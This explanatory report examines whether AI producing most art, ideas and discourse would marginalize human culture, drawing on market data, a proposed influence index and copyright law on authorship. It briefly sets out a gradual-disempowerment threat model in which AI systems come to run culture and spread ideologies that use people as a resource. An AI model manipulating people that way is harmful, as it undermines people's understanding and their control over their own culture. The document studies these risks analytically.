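# Human cultural marginalization when AI produces most art, ideas and discourse

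## A future in which machines make most culture

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human cultural marginalization, in which AI systems make most of the art, ideas and public discussion that people take in, while people go on writing, composing, painting and arguing on a small scale. A group is marginalized in this sense when it loses influence on the common culture relative to others, which can happen even while its own output grows. People disagree about whether this will happen, and about whether it would mean that AI had replaced humanity in some sense, that people had lost something different, or that they had lost nothing that matters.

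Much of the writing on the dangers of AI deals with sudden events, such as an attack with a new weapon or a seizure of power by an AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could instead lose control gradually. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human work and thought, and that AI could remove this dependence. The paper argues that this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly to extinction. People could lose their influence over culture, one of the three systems it examines, even while they remained safe and rich.

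### What counts as culture

Culture is the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people learn from one another and pass on. The list follows Kulveit and colleagues, who use the word broadly. The part about learning follows Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023). *Machine culture*, their paper, defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social transmission. Films, recipes, currencies and customary ways of settling quarrels are all culture in this sense.

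Scholars have never agreed on what culture is. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that some take it to be the sum of collective human experience, while others think it impossible to measure or even incoherent. This report needs to settle only whether something a machine made can be culture. If only human products counted, all culture would stay human by definition, even if people read or heard very little of it, and we could not ask whether machines make most culture. Brinkmann and colleagues include machine products, and use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. On that usage, a song that an AI system composed is part of culture once people sing it and teach it to their children.

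The printing press spread what people had written, and the camera gave them a new way to make pictures, but neither could create a book or film by itself. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every role it plays in the evolution of culture. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) also distinguishes technologies that amplified human participation from one that could replace it.

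Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that the large models behind today's chatbots and image generators belong in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, because they let people use information that others have accumulated. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and letter writers. If they are right, much apparently machine-made culture is human culture rearranged, and counting works by whether a person or a machine made them exaggerates how much people's role in culture has shrunk.

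Their argument concerned the models of early 2025, and they allowed that a future artificial system might form its own beliefs and goals. James Evans, a sociologist and one of the four authors, has since written with Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan that the same model is both an instrument for reading culture and "a new actor rewriting it". The three still class AI as a cultural and social technology, but they give it a larger role in culture than that of a library catalogue, one of the comparisons in the earlier article.

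### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence, starting with the economy, where influence is easier to measure. Labour has received around 60% of US income for over a century. If AI did the work and this share fell towards zero, people might experience relative disempowerment: they could still live well on returns from capital, redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems would make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI operations had bid up the price of land and energy.

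The same pair of terms applies to culture:

- Relative disempowerment: humans stay well off and may create more than before, but lose their relative influence.
- Absolute disempowerment: humans can no longer understand, take part in or benefit from the culture around them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative case in which AI systems produce most entertainment and teaching material, still for people. Human creators give AI systems high-level direction or work in niches where people value human-made work but where it has little effect outside. Kulveit and colleagues give the Indigenous peoples of North America as a present-day example. Many of their artists have better tools, a wider reach and closer ties with other tribes than earlier generations had, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The comparison is imperfect because conquest and the loss of land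 came first for these peoples, and the culture that crowded theirs out was also human.

The same paper describes two forms of the absolute case. Culture may change too fast for people to make sense of the works and meanings around them. Or it may become harmful, with AI systems spreading ideologies that use people as a resource in conflicts they barely understand. In the most extreme outcome, cultural systems would be run mainly by and for AI.

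People who cannot understand or benefit from the culture they live in are badly off, and hardly anyone would need a theory of replacement to object to that. The relative case is harder because nobody in it is hungry, persecuted or forbidden to paint. If something has gone wrong, it must be the change of position itself. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a world would be harmless for long, since people in it would have less power to steer culture away from harmful ideas and practices. One can take that doubt seriously and still ask whether anything would be wrong with the relative case if it lasted.

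### The reference case

A single imaginary world with definite numbers helps keep the question fixed. The numbers are invented, not forecasts, and do not even match the present. *Creative Markets are being Swamped* (McLennan, 2026) reports from trade figures that more than four million book titles came out in 2025 in the United States alone, a rise of 32% that AI only partly explains.

In the invented world, people used to make one million works a year, including books, songs, films, pictures and essays, and nobody else made any. Then AI systems began to make works too, and after some decades the position is as follows.

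| | Before | Reference case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works that humans make each year | 1 million | 2 million |
| Works that machines make each year | none | 998 million |
| Human share of new works | 100% | 0.2% |
| Share of people's attention that goes to human works | 100% | 5% |
| Widely adopted new ideas or styles that begin with a human | 100 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

People are safe and prosperous, and anyone who wants to create something can. They create twice as much as their grandparents did. Machine-made works are intended for people, who understand and mostly enjoy them, and nobody forces anyone to choose them over human works.

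The human share of new works, or output share, has fallen from everything to one work in five hundred. Human output doubled, so the fall comes entirely from what machines added. Attention share is the fraction of people's viewing, reading and listening time that goes to works humans made. Someone who spends five hours a day on these activities gives human works fifteen minutes. That is a small share, but an average human work gets about 26 times as much attention as an average machine work, so people in this world clearly still care who made a work.

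The last row is a rough stand-in for influence share, the fraction of change in the common culture that is due to human contributions. It counts only where new things originate, which is one part of influence. The board game Go shows the difficulty on a small scale. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, in part with moves that no strong player would have expected from a human. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of human play had barely improved between 1950 and that year, and then rose suddenly. Some of the rise came from players copying the program, but they had also begun to develop moves unlike AlphaGo's and unlike those of earlier players. Counting by origin would attribute the change in style to the machine, which is only partly right. In the reference case, "one in a hundred" therefore does not mean that people contribute nothing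 to the other ninety-nine. They may vary, combine or argue about them.

Sahoo separates three ways in which AI could displace people from culture: by producing the works, by selecting which works reach whom, and by becoming the partner with whom people discuss their values. The table covers only production, and a good deal may depend on the other two. An inhabitant who picks her own reading and discusses it with friends lives differently from one whose AI companion picks it and discusses it with her, though both fit the table. The table also doesn't establish whether a work counts as a machine's if a person typed a sentence to ask for it. For now, a work counts as a machine's if the machine determined its content, with the hard borderline cases left aside.

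### Three answers

Someone who looked at this world could say that AI has replaced humanity, because it now makes most of the culture that people used to make. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has expressed somewhat similar views. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, a report on his appearance at Davos in January 2026, he argued that AI will take over everything made of words, including laws, books and religions, and that its skill with language threatens the core of human identity. In his view, people might keep feelings without words and the wisdom of the body.

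One could also say that humanity has lost something serious without being replaced. People are still there and still sing, but they no longer have much say in where their culture goes. Kulveit and colleagues take a similar position on the economy, calling relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life falls. They mean that people would lose the ability to direct resources to ends they have chosen. The ability to direct culture may not matter in the same way, because nobody has ever directed culture as a government directs a budget.

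One could also argue that nothing important has been lost. People have more to read and hear than ever, they like it, and those who enjoy making things make more of them. Even before machines made most culture, most people never made anything that spread, and some people living with the change would call it a plain improvement. The closest Kulveit and colleagues come to this view is conceding that the relative case in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", before they turn to their worry about steering. They stop well short of welcoming it, but the concession differs strikingly from what they wrote about the economy. It suggests that even people alarmed by the general trend find the cultural case harder to condemn by itself.

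The people who give these answers agree on every figure in the table, and they could also agree on how much they would dislike living in that future. The choice between "replacement" and "serious loss" therefore looks like a disagreement about which word to use.

Whether the reference case counts as replacement matters in practice once a government, a company or a treaty guarantees that AI will never replace humans. If the guarantee covers the reference case, whoever gave it has to prevent a world in which everyone is alive, free and well off, and may have to limit what machines publish or interfere with what people choose to watch. If it does not, the reference case can come about in full without breaching the guarantee, and people who thought it protected their place in culture will find that it covered only worse outcomes.

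Political language already has this ambiguity. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than 900 people and 313 organizations reject what they call a race to replace. AFP reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) that the declaration's supporters range from the conservative Steve Bannon to progressives, labor unions and faith groups. In the preamble, the signers describe "humans replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and in the next sentence they condemn a fringe that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself". They use "replace" for both the loss of a role and the loss of humanity altogether. In the reference case, people clearly lose their role as the main creators. Whether this also replaces humanity depends on how one defines humanity, which the declaration does not do.

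The demand for human control doesn't settle the question either. The signers want humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In the reference case, people may have done exactly that, choosing one evening's entertainment at a time until they had handed over most of their culture without ever voting on it.

Drafters may not be able to wait for experience to clarify the wording either. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some long-lasting agreements benefit all sides only if the parties make them early, while they still share the same uncertainty about the future. If a guarantee against replacement were such an agreement, its drafters would have to decide whether "replace" covers the loss of cultural authorship before anyone had lived in a world like the one in the table.

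## How small a share is marginal: works, attention and influence

In the reference case, people make 0.2% of new works, receive 5% of the attention, and start 1% of the ideas and styles that spread. How badly people have been marginalized depends on which of these shares matters, so each needs a definition precise enough to measure.

### Output share and attention share

Output share is the fraction of all new works in a period that humans made:

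> Output share = human works / (human works + machine works)

In the reference case this is 2 million / (2 million + 998 million), or 0.2%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a work. A haiku and a thousand-page novel each count once. So does a picture that someone generates, glances at and deletes, unless the count excludes unpublished works. Output share is also easy to manipulate. Anyone with enough computing power could halve it in the reference case by generating another billion songs, even if nobody played them.

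Attention share ignores unplayed songs, because it counts time rather than works:

> Attention share = hours spent on human works / hours spent on all works

For human works to hold half of all attention with the same output, the average human work in the reference case would have to get 499 times as much attention as the average machine work, instead of 26 times. This could easily happen because people's time is limited. When machines add works that nobody opens, the average attention per machine work falls, and the ratio rises even if nobody's tastes change.

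Researchers can rarely observe hours of attention, so they mostly use sales or streams. These are rough substitutes, since people buy books they never read and play music while thinking about something else.

### Influence share

To define influence share, the part of cultural change that is due to people, choose a period and compare the culture at its end with two imaginary alternatives. In one of them, people contributed nothing new during the period. In the other, machines contributed nothing new. Then:

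> Influence share = difference without humans / (difference without humans + difference without machines)

Here "difference without humans" means how much the culture at the end of the period would have differed from the actual one without the human contributions. "Difference without machines" means the same for the machine contributions.

Suppose that 1,000 new stories, phrases, styles and standards come into wide use over some decades and that, as in the reference case, people started 10 of them and machines started 990. The 990 would be missing without the machines. Suppose also that without people, their own 10 would be missing and 320 of the machines' 990 would have turned out quite differently, because people varied them, combined them or argued about them. People's influence share is then 330 / (330 + 990), or 25%. If people had instead left the machines' 990 unchanged, which the table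 in the reference case also allows, their share would be 10 / (10 + 990), or 1%.

The period over which influence is measured needs a starting date. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a counterfactual test of this kind for copyright: an AI output infringes on an existing work if the system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Under the same test applied to all human works at once, practically every AI output would depend on them, and human influence would stay near 100% forever. That might suit people who think, like Farrell and colleagues, that large models mainly give access to what humans have accumulated, but it would make a loss of influence impossible by definition. With a starting date, everything older counts as a common inheritance, and influence is measured by who has changed it since.

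The test has flaws even with a date. If a person and a machine independently launch the same style in the same month, the style remains when either one is removed, so neither gets any credit. There is also no agreed way to measure how different two cultures are, and nobody can rerun history without one group's contributions. Researchers therefore have to estimate influence share from indirect evidence, and their estimates will be much less certain than a count of songs.

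Humans can have a large share by one of these three measures and a small share by another. People might ignore nearly all of the machines' 998 million works and spend most of their time on human ones, so that humans have a tiny share of output but a large share of attention. Or people might read only human novelists and watch only human presenters, who took their plots and opinions from chatbots. The human share of attention would then be close to 100%, while the human share of influence could be low. Influence could also be high while attention is low. A few thousand people could write things that hardly anyone reads directly but that AI systems turn into millions of popular variations, and much of the culture would be different without those writers.

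### Music on Deezer

The best measurements of output and attention on one platform come from Deezer, a French music streaming service that has run a detector for AI-generated music since January 2025. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts the AI share of daily uploads at roughly 10% that month. The daily counts below come from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026), Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026) for January 2026, and Deezer's own July announcement, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

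| | AI tracks per day | AI share of uploads | Other tracks per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 |

The number of other tracks has hardly changed. As in the reference case, the human share has fallen because machines added music, not because people stopped uploading it. The latest figures, from a Deezer press release of October 2026, are about the same as June's. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and more than half of all deliveries "on peak days", so AI tracks do not yet exceed half of uploads every day.

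Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Errors that small would barely affect the table, although these are the company's own figures for its own product. A bigger limitation is that the detector counts only fully AI-generated tracks. If a musician wrote the words and had a program compose the rest, the song may or may not be counted.

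AI-generated music has a much smaller share of listening than of new uploads. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and many of those streams are fraudulent. Deezer found that "up to 85%" of streams of such tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. The 85% is a maximum for one year, although Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reported it as a flat rate. If the maximum still applied, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

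Deezer attributes AI music's low share of streams to its own practice of removing AI tracks from recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share doesn't show that listeners have heard AI music and rejected it. Other services may not remove these tracks, and their listeners may hear more of them. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in convincing people that AI music is flooding streaming services and that its own defences work.

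The two percentages also have different bases, because uploads are new works while streams draw on the whole catalogue, including everything people recorded before music generators existed. Paste puts the catalogue at 120 million songs. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, so AI tracks may make up between a tenth and a third of the catalogue, depending on how many Deezer has since deleted. That share is a fairer comparison for the 1–3% than the 50% is, and it leaves a smaller but still large gap.

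Some AI music has reached people who never looked for it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library, while 74% of streaming users in an accompanying poll thought they had none. Because one track is enough to be counted, the 57% figure measures how many people AI music has reached, and its share of their attention could still be well under 1%. People who switch services may also differ from people who stay.

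Occasionally an AI song does very well. *Celebrate Me*, a track made with the generator Suno and credited to an artist called IngaRose, was reported in April 2026 to have reached number one on the US iTunes chart (Simpson 2026, *Daily deliveries keep increasing*). Simpson notes that few people still get their music from iTunes, so it's unclear how many copies that took.

### Text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the public web contains AI text, using 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 sites. The pages come from 71 snapshots that the Common Crawl archive made between January 2019 and August 2026. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

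The study by Visokay and colleagues handles detection error better than most. A study that just reports how many pages a detector flags will include the detector's mistakes, which vary with language, length and type of site. The researchers ran one detector on every page and another on the English ones, then used texts of known origin to estimate how often each missed AI writing. They estimated false alarms from pages dating from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. A statistical model then corrected the totals, giving a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.

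Some error probably survives the correction. The corrected figures for 2019 still range from 0.8% to 4.9% between groups of sites, though hardly anyone was writing web pages with language models then. The increase of 21.7 points since December 2021 is therefore more reliable than the level. Errors matter more for single works, because correcting for a known rate of false alarms across millions of pages doesn't identify which pages were wrongly flagged. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its 2026 winner under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly the whole story. The author denied using AI, and the matter was still unsettled when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

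The 24% overstates how much machines have written, because it includes pages that people wrote and then had a chatbot revise. It also covers all pages that existed at the time, old and new. Among newly published English articles, the AI share rose steeply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026, according to work by the firm Graphite that Visokay and colleagues summarize. Even if that share stops rising, the AI share of the whole web can keep growing, because old human pages make up less of the total each year.

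AI text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites with PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes small businesses and personal sites. The two least central groups account for almost four-fifths of the total increase in AI text. AI text appeared on about 6% of government and university pages (.gov and .edu), compared with 29.5% of .com pages.

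PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on a site, so it is a crude measure of attention. Over the whole period, the most central group held about 4% of pages but 30% of the PageRank. Weighting pages by PageRank would bring the AI share below 24%. Real readers don't click at random; many arrive from search engines, and some now get their answers from a chatbot without opening a page.

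Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. It found detectable AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly at small local papers.

### Books that contain AI text

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. They ran the full text of each book through the AI-text detector Pangram and matched the results with daily sales from a large publisher's database. None of the books carried a statement on whether it contained AI text.

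A book counted as having "substantial AI text" if the detector flagged more than a quarter of its passages. Such books made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales around their release. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales, and the rest had lighter AI use. On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none. Among the top 5% of sellers, only 10% of books had substantial AI text.

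The percentages depend on the threshold for counting a book as AI-heavy. With a threshold of 10% of passages instead of 25%, AI-heavy books are 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales. With a threshold of 50%, they are 15% and 7.9%. Detector error probably matters less than the choice of threshold, because Pangram's error rates were well below 1% in tests on held-out texts, though those tests did not use these novels. The sample also excluded books with practically no sales. If AI-written books are especially common among those, the AI share of all books on offer is larger than 20%, and the gap between output and attention is wider than in this sample.

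The gap seems to be narrowing. AI-heavy books went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. This doesn't conflict with the 12.1% figure, which covers the first months of every book since 2023, while the 20% covers all the sampled books on sale in that quarter. Self-published genre fiction is only one part of the book market, and its readers want many new books of a familiar kind, so these figures can't be applied to literary novels or history books.

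Human authors lost income as well as share. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period while revenue grew 9-fold, so revenue per book fell. Even among books with no AI text, it fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genre groups. It rose 35% in the eighth group, fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI text had spread latest and least. This fits with AI books taking sales from human ones, but the comparison is observational, and genres differ in many other ways.

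### Markets for images, and whether human sellers left

The causal evidence is better for pictures. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 the marketplace began to admit AI-generated images if the sellers labelled them, but it kept them out of some categories. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that images containing brand names remained closed to AI for legal reasons. The researchers could use the closed categories as a control group, comparing their production and sales with those of the open categories to separate the effect of admitting AI from other changes in the market.

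In the 2026 results, admitting AI raised the number of new images by 136% and total sales by 82%. The number of new images made without AI fell by 15%, their sales fell by 28%, and the number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%. The 2025 version, which had smaller estimates overall, estimated that about 23% of non-AI sellers left.

If these percentages share the same starting point, images made without AI fell from 100% to about 36% of new production and from 100% to about 40% of sales. Unlike on Deezer, the two shares are almost equal, even though buyers could see the labels. This is probably because someone who needs a picture of a petrol pump for an article doesn't much care who made it, while listeners may care more about who is singing. The study relies on sellers to label honestly, so any unlabelled AI images would make the human share look too high.

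Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar withdrawal on Pixiv, a platform for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. They followed creators who were already on the platform when a well-known image generator launched and who did not adopt AI as their main tool. Illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs many images in a consistent style. Illustrators also cut back more if they drew characters from series where AI images had become common, such as Pokémon, which makes it more likely that AI contributed to the decline.

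In the reference case, people make twice as many works as before, but on the stock image platform and on Pixiv, people working without AI contributed fewer. They may have kept making pictures and shown them elsewhere or only to friends. Still, the human share of a market can fall because people contribute less to it, and not only because machines add more.

### The Cultural Human Influence Index

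None of these measurements covers influence. Sahoo, in the workshop paper that separated production, selection and participation, also proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index that would track how far the culture of a country or region remains under human control. It is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

> Index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

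The weights add up to 1, and citizen assemblies would set them in each place. The scores work as follows:

- Production is 1 minus the AI share of people's attention, averaged over fields such as music and news. Despite its name, it is an attention share and not an output share. The assemblies would also decide how much each field counts.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what to show people that humans meaningfully oversee, with channels that reach more people counting for more.
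- Participation is the time people spend interacting with other people, divided by that time plus the time they spend interacting with AI.
- Diversity compares the variety of AI-generated culture with the variety of human culture in the same place, using a standard measure of how evenly things are spread over categories such as languages and artistic traditions. It reaches 1 once AI culture is at least as varied as the human baseline.

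The index is better than a count of works, because it covers who chooses what people see and whom they talk to. It is a proposal, though, and Sahoo leaves empirical testing to future work. The addition also hides a good deal. Take two invented countries, with equal weights of 0.25:

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Selection | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Participation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
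| Diversity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Index | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The index can be the same for two countries that an artist would find very different to live in. Machines might make nearly everything that people watch and read in one country, while people decide what to show one another; in the other, people might make nearly everything, while algorithms decide who sees it. Sahoo partly guards against this by proposing that a sharp fall in any single score should trigger a review. That helps only if officials look at the four scores separately, and if they do, the total adds little.

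The diversity score measures how varied AI culture is, which has no necessary connection with human influence. In a place where people make nothing that anyone attends to, oversee no selection and talk only to AI, an index of human influence should be zero. But if the AI culture there is varied enough, the diversity score is 1 and the index is 0.25. Different assemblies would also choose different weights, so two countries with identical cultures could get different results, and a country's index could change suddenly because its assembly had changed the weights.

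Most importantly, the four scores show only who is doing something now, not whether later culture would be different if they hadn't done it.

### Which share a claim of marginalization needs

A claim that human culture has been marginalized needs evidence that the human share of influence has fallen, because a work affects a culture by changing what people go on to say, make or believe. A fall in the human share of output isn't enough, since a million AI songs that nobody plays change nothing for listeners.

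Attention share is better evidence of influence than share of works, because works mostly have to reach people to influence them. But it can overstate or understate influence. A bestselling human novel that repeats an old formula may have no lasting influence, while a work that no person reads can still have an effect if it enters the training data of the next AI model, as much of the public web does. Anyone who infers a loss of influence from a loss of attention should explain why the two move together in that case.

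Measurements up to late 2026 show that machines' share of new works has risen a lot in several fields, as has their share of sales in genre fiction and stock images. The fields differ too much to give one figure for culture as a whole, and nobody has measured share of influence in any of them. It is reasonable to suspect that human influence on stock photography has fallen, but an upload count from Deezer gives little reason to suspect the same of music.

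Marginalization comes in degrees, and on the definition used here it begins as soon as the human share of influence drops below 100%. Being marginal requires a share below 50%, since a group responsible for a third of all cultural change still matters. A group is more naturally called marginal when later culture would be almost the same without its contributions. In the example with 1,000 new stories, phrases, styles and standards, people with an influence share of 25% are not marginal, because a third of the new culture would be missing or quite different without them, even though machines started 99% of it. People with an influence share of 1% are marginal, although they make as many works and hold as much attention as the first group.

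## What separates an author from an audience, and why it might matter

To judge how much of a culture is human, we first have to decide who made each work, which is often unclear when AI was involved. Cultural authorship means making or deciding the content of works and ideas that others take up. Audiences receive, choose among and respond to works and ideas, but don't determine their content. A woman who types "a sad song about my grandmother's boat" into a music generator is partly an author and partly an audience, since she contributes something to the song, but less than a songwriter would.

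### Control, intention and answerability

Authorship normally involves three things:

- Control: details of the work depend on the author's decisions, so it would have been different if she had decided differently.
- Intention: she meant the work to be roughly as it is, or saw what she had made and meant to keep it.
- Answerability: other people can fairly ask her why the work is as it is, and praise or blame her for it.

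Intention, control and responsibility don't always go together. A politician whose memoir was ghostwritten has to answer for its contents but controlled few of its sentences. A painter who flings paint at a canvas doesn't control where each drop lands, but she intended to fling it and decided whether to keep the result. Control is the most useful of the three for comparing cases because it comes in degrees. It isn't enough by itself, though, since the wind controls the shape of a sand dune and nobody calls the wind an author or looks for an intention behind the shape.

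An AI system that composes a song controls its content, but people disagree about whether the system intends anything, and hardly anyone holds it responsible if the song is bad. Humans can therefore lose authorship without machines fully gaining it. If AI systems have no intentions, the 998 million machine-made works in the reference case have no complete author, but people have no more control over those works than they would if the systems did have intentions.

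### From writing a song to listening to one

The song about the boat could come about in several ways, which form a ladder from most control to least.

| What the woman does | What she decides | What she leaves to someone or something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the song | Words, tune and form | The conventions she borrows |
| Edits a machine's draft | The lines she changes | The lines she keeps |
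| Prompts a machine repeatedly | Subject, mood, style, when to stop | Most words and notes |
| Commissions a songwriter | Subject, mood, whether to accept it | Most words and notes |
| Chooses among finished songs | Which song to play | Everything in the song |
| Listens to what comes on | What the song means to her | The song and the choice of it |

Even a songwriter starts from chords, rhymes and forms that other people invented. The media theorist Lev Manovich, in *The Future of Art?*, suspects that most artworks combine existing elements and rarely introduce anything new, so an artist works much like someone assembling an outfit from her wardrobe. A listener choosing a song and a songwriter writing one may be doing the same kind of thing, but the songwriter makes far more yes-or-no decisions. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N of them, so a listener who chooses a song from a list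 of 1,000 makes about ten. A songwriter who picks each word of a 40-word verse from 32 plausible candidates makes 40 × 5, or 200.

Repeated prompting takes a lot of effort but may involve fewer decisions than it seems. In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a state art competition. He entered prompts at least 624 times, according to a court filing, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Midjourney showed him four images each time, he saw 2,496, and picking one was equivalent to about eleven yes-or-no decisions. His prompts decided more than that, including subject, tone, colour and period, but they still left a great deal open. The filing includes twelve pictures that Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which differ in the shape of the jug, the shade of green and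 the colour of the owl's eyes. When another user asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, several of the bunnies had high ears, one lacked an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

Counting someone's decisions measures how much they decided but not how much each decision mattered. Whether the grandmother drowns at the end of the song is a single decision, but it may matter more than the whole second verse.

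For the woman, prompting a machine is much like commissioning a songwriter. The Copyright Office also compares prompting to commissioning, since a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts hasn't painted the picture. But a human songwriter decides the words and notes of a commissioned song, while no human decides them when she prompts a machine. Her own share of the authorship is about the same either way, but humanity's is much smaller when she uses the machine. A culture of patrons and painters is fully human even though most patrons can't paint, but a culture of people prompting machines might not be.

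Choosing can also become authorship if someone chooses many things and arranges them. An anthologist decides which poems appear side by side, and readers may adopt her view of which poets belong together. Someone who only picks a film to watch tonight decides nothing about what is in it. If millions of people pick the same kind of film, they will influence what studios and AI systems make next, but each person has only a small effect, and nobody has to intend the outcome.

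### Interpreting as a kind of making

One could reply that audiences were never as passive as the ladder suggests. Roland Barthes argued in his 1967 essay *The Death of the Author* that a text gets its unity from its reader rather than its writer. One listener can hear the boat song as about death and another as about leaving home, and neither interpretation comes from the person who typed the prompt or from the program. If interpreting is making, people in the reference case make meaning all day from machine-made material, and have lost much less than the table suggests.

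Some interpretation is clearly authorship. A singer who performs an old song slowly and in a minor key changes what her listeners hear, and a reviewer can change what thousands of people think a film is about. In the example with 1,000 new stories, phrases, styles and standards, most of people's influence came from what they did with things machines had started.

Private interpretation is different because nobody else takes it up. The woman's thoughts about her grandmother matter to her, but they don't change the song for anyone else. If private interpretation counted as cultural authorship, a person who spent her life watching films alone would be as much an author as the people who made them, and no change in who makes culture could reduce anyone's authorship. It is better to treat interpretation as valuable in its own right, and as authorship when it reaches other people in a form they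 can use.

### Where copyright law draws the line

US copyright law has to decide who counts as an author, since it protects only works of authorship. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his AI system as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

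The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so the judges looked to its other provisions and held that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Joint authors must intend their contributions to form a single work, and the judges wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. The judges did not make any one of these features a condition of authorship, and pointed out that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights.

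On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The appeals court's decision therefore stands, although the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the justices could still consider the human-authorship requirement in another case.

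Thaler's case was easy because he had said that the machine made the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office addressed harder cases in a January 2025 report. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report's main conclusion that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. The Office had tested this by having an AI system draw a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details that the prompt had not specified, including the cat's breed, pose and expression and a stray human hand.

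People who use AI can still get copyright in what they contribute. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office registered Kristina Kashtanova's text and arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which came from Midjourney. It was also willing to consider registering Allen's Photoshop changes to his picture if he gave up his claim to the underlying Midjourney image. Allen refused and sued. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as still pending, with both sides asking the judge to decide it without a trial.

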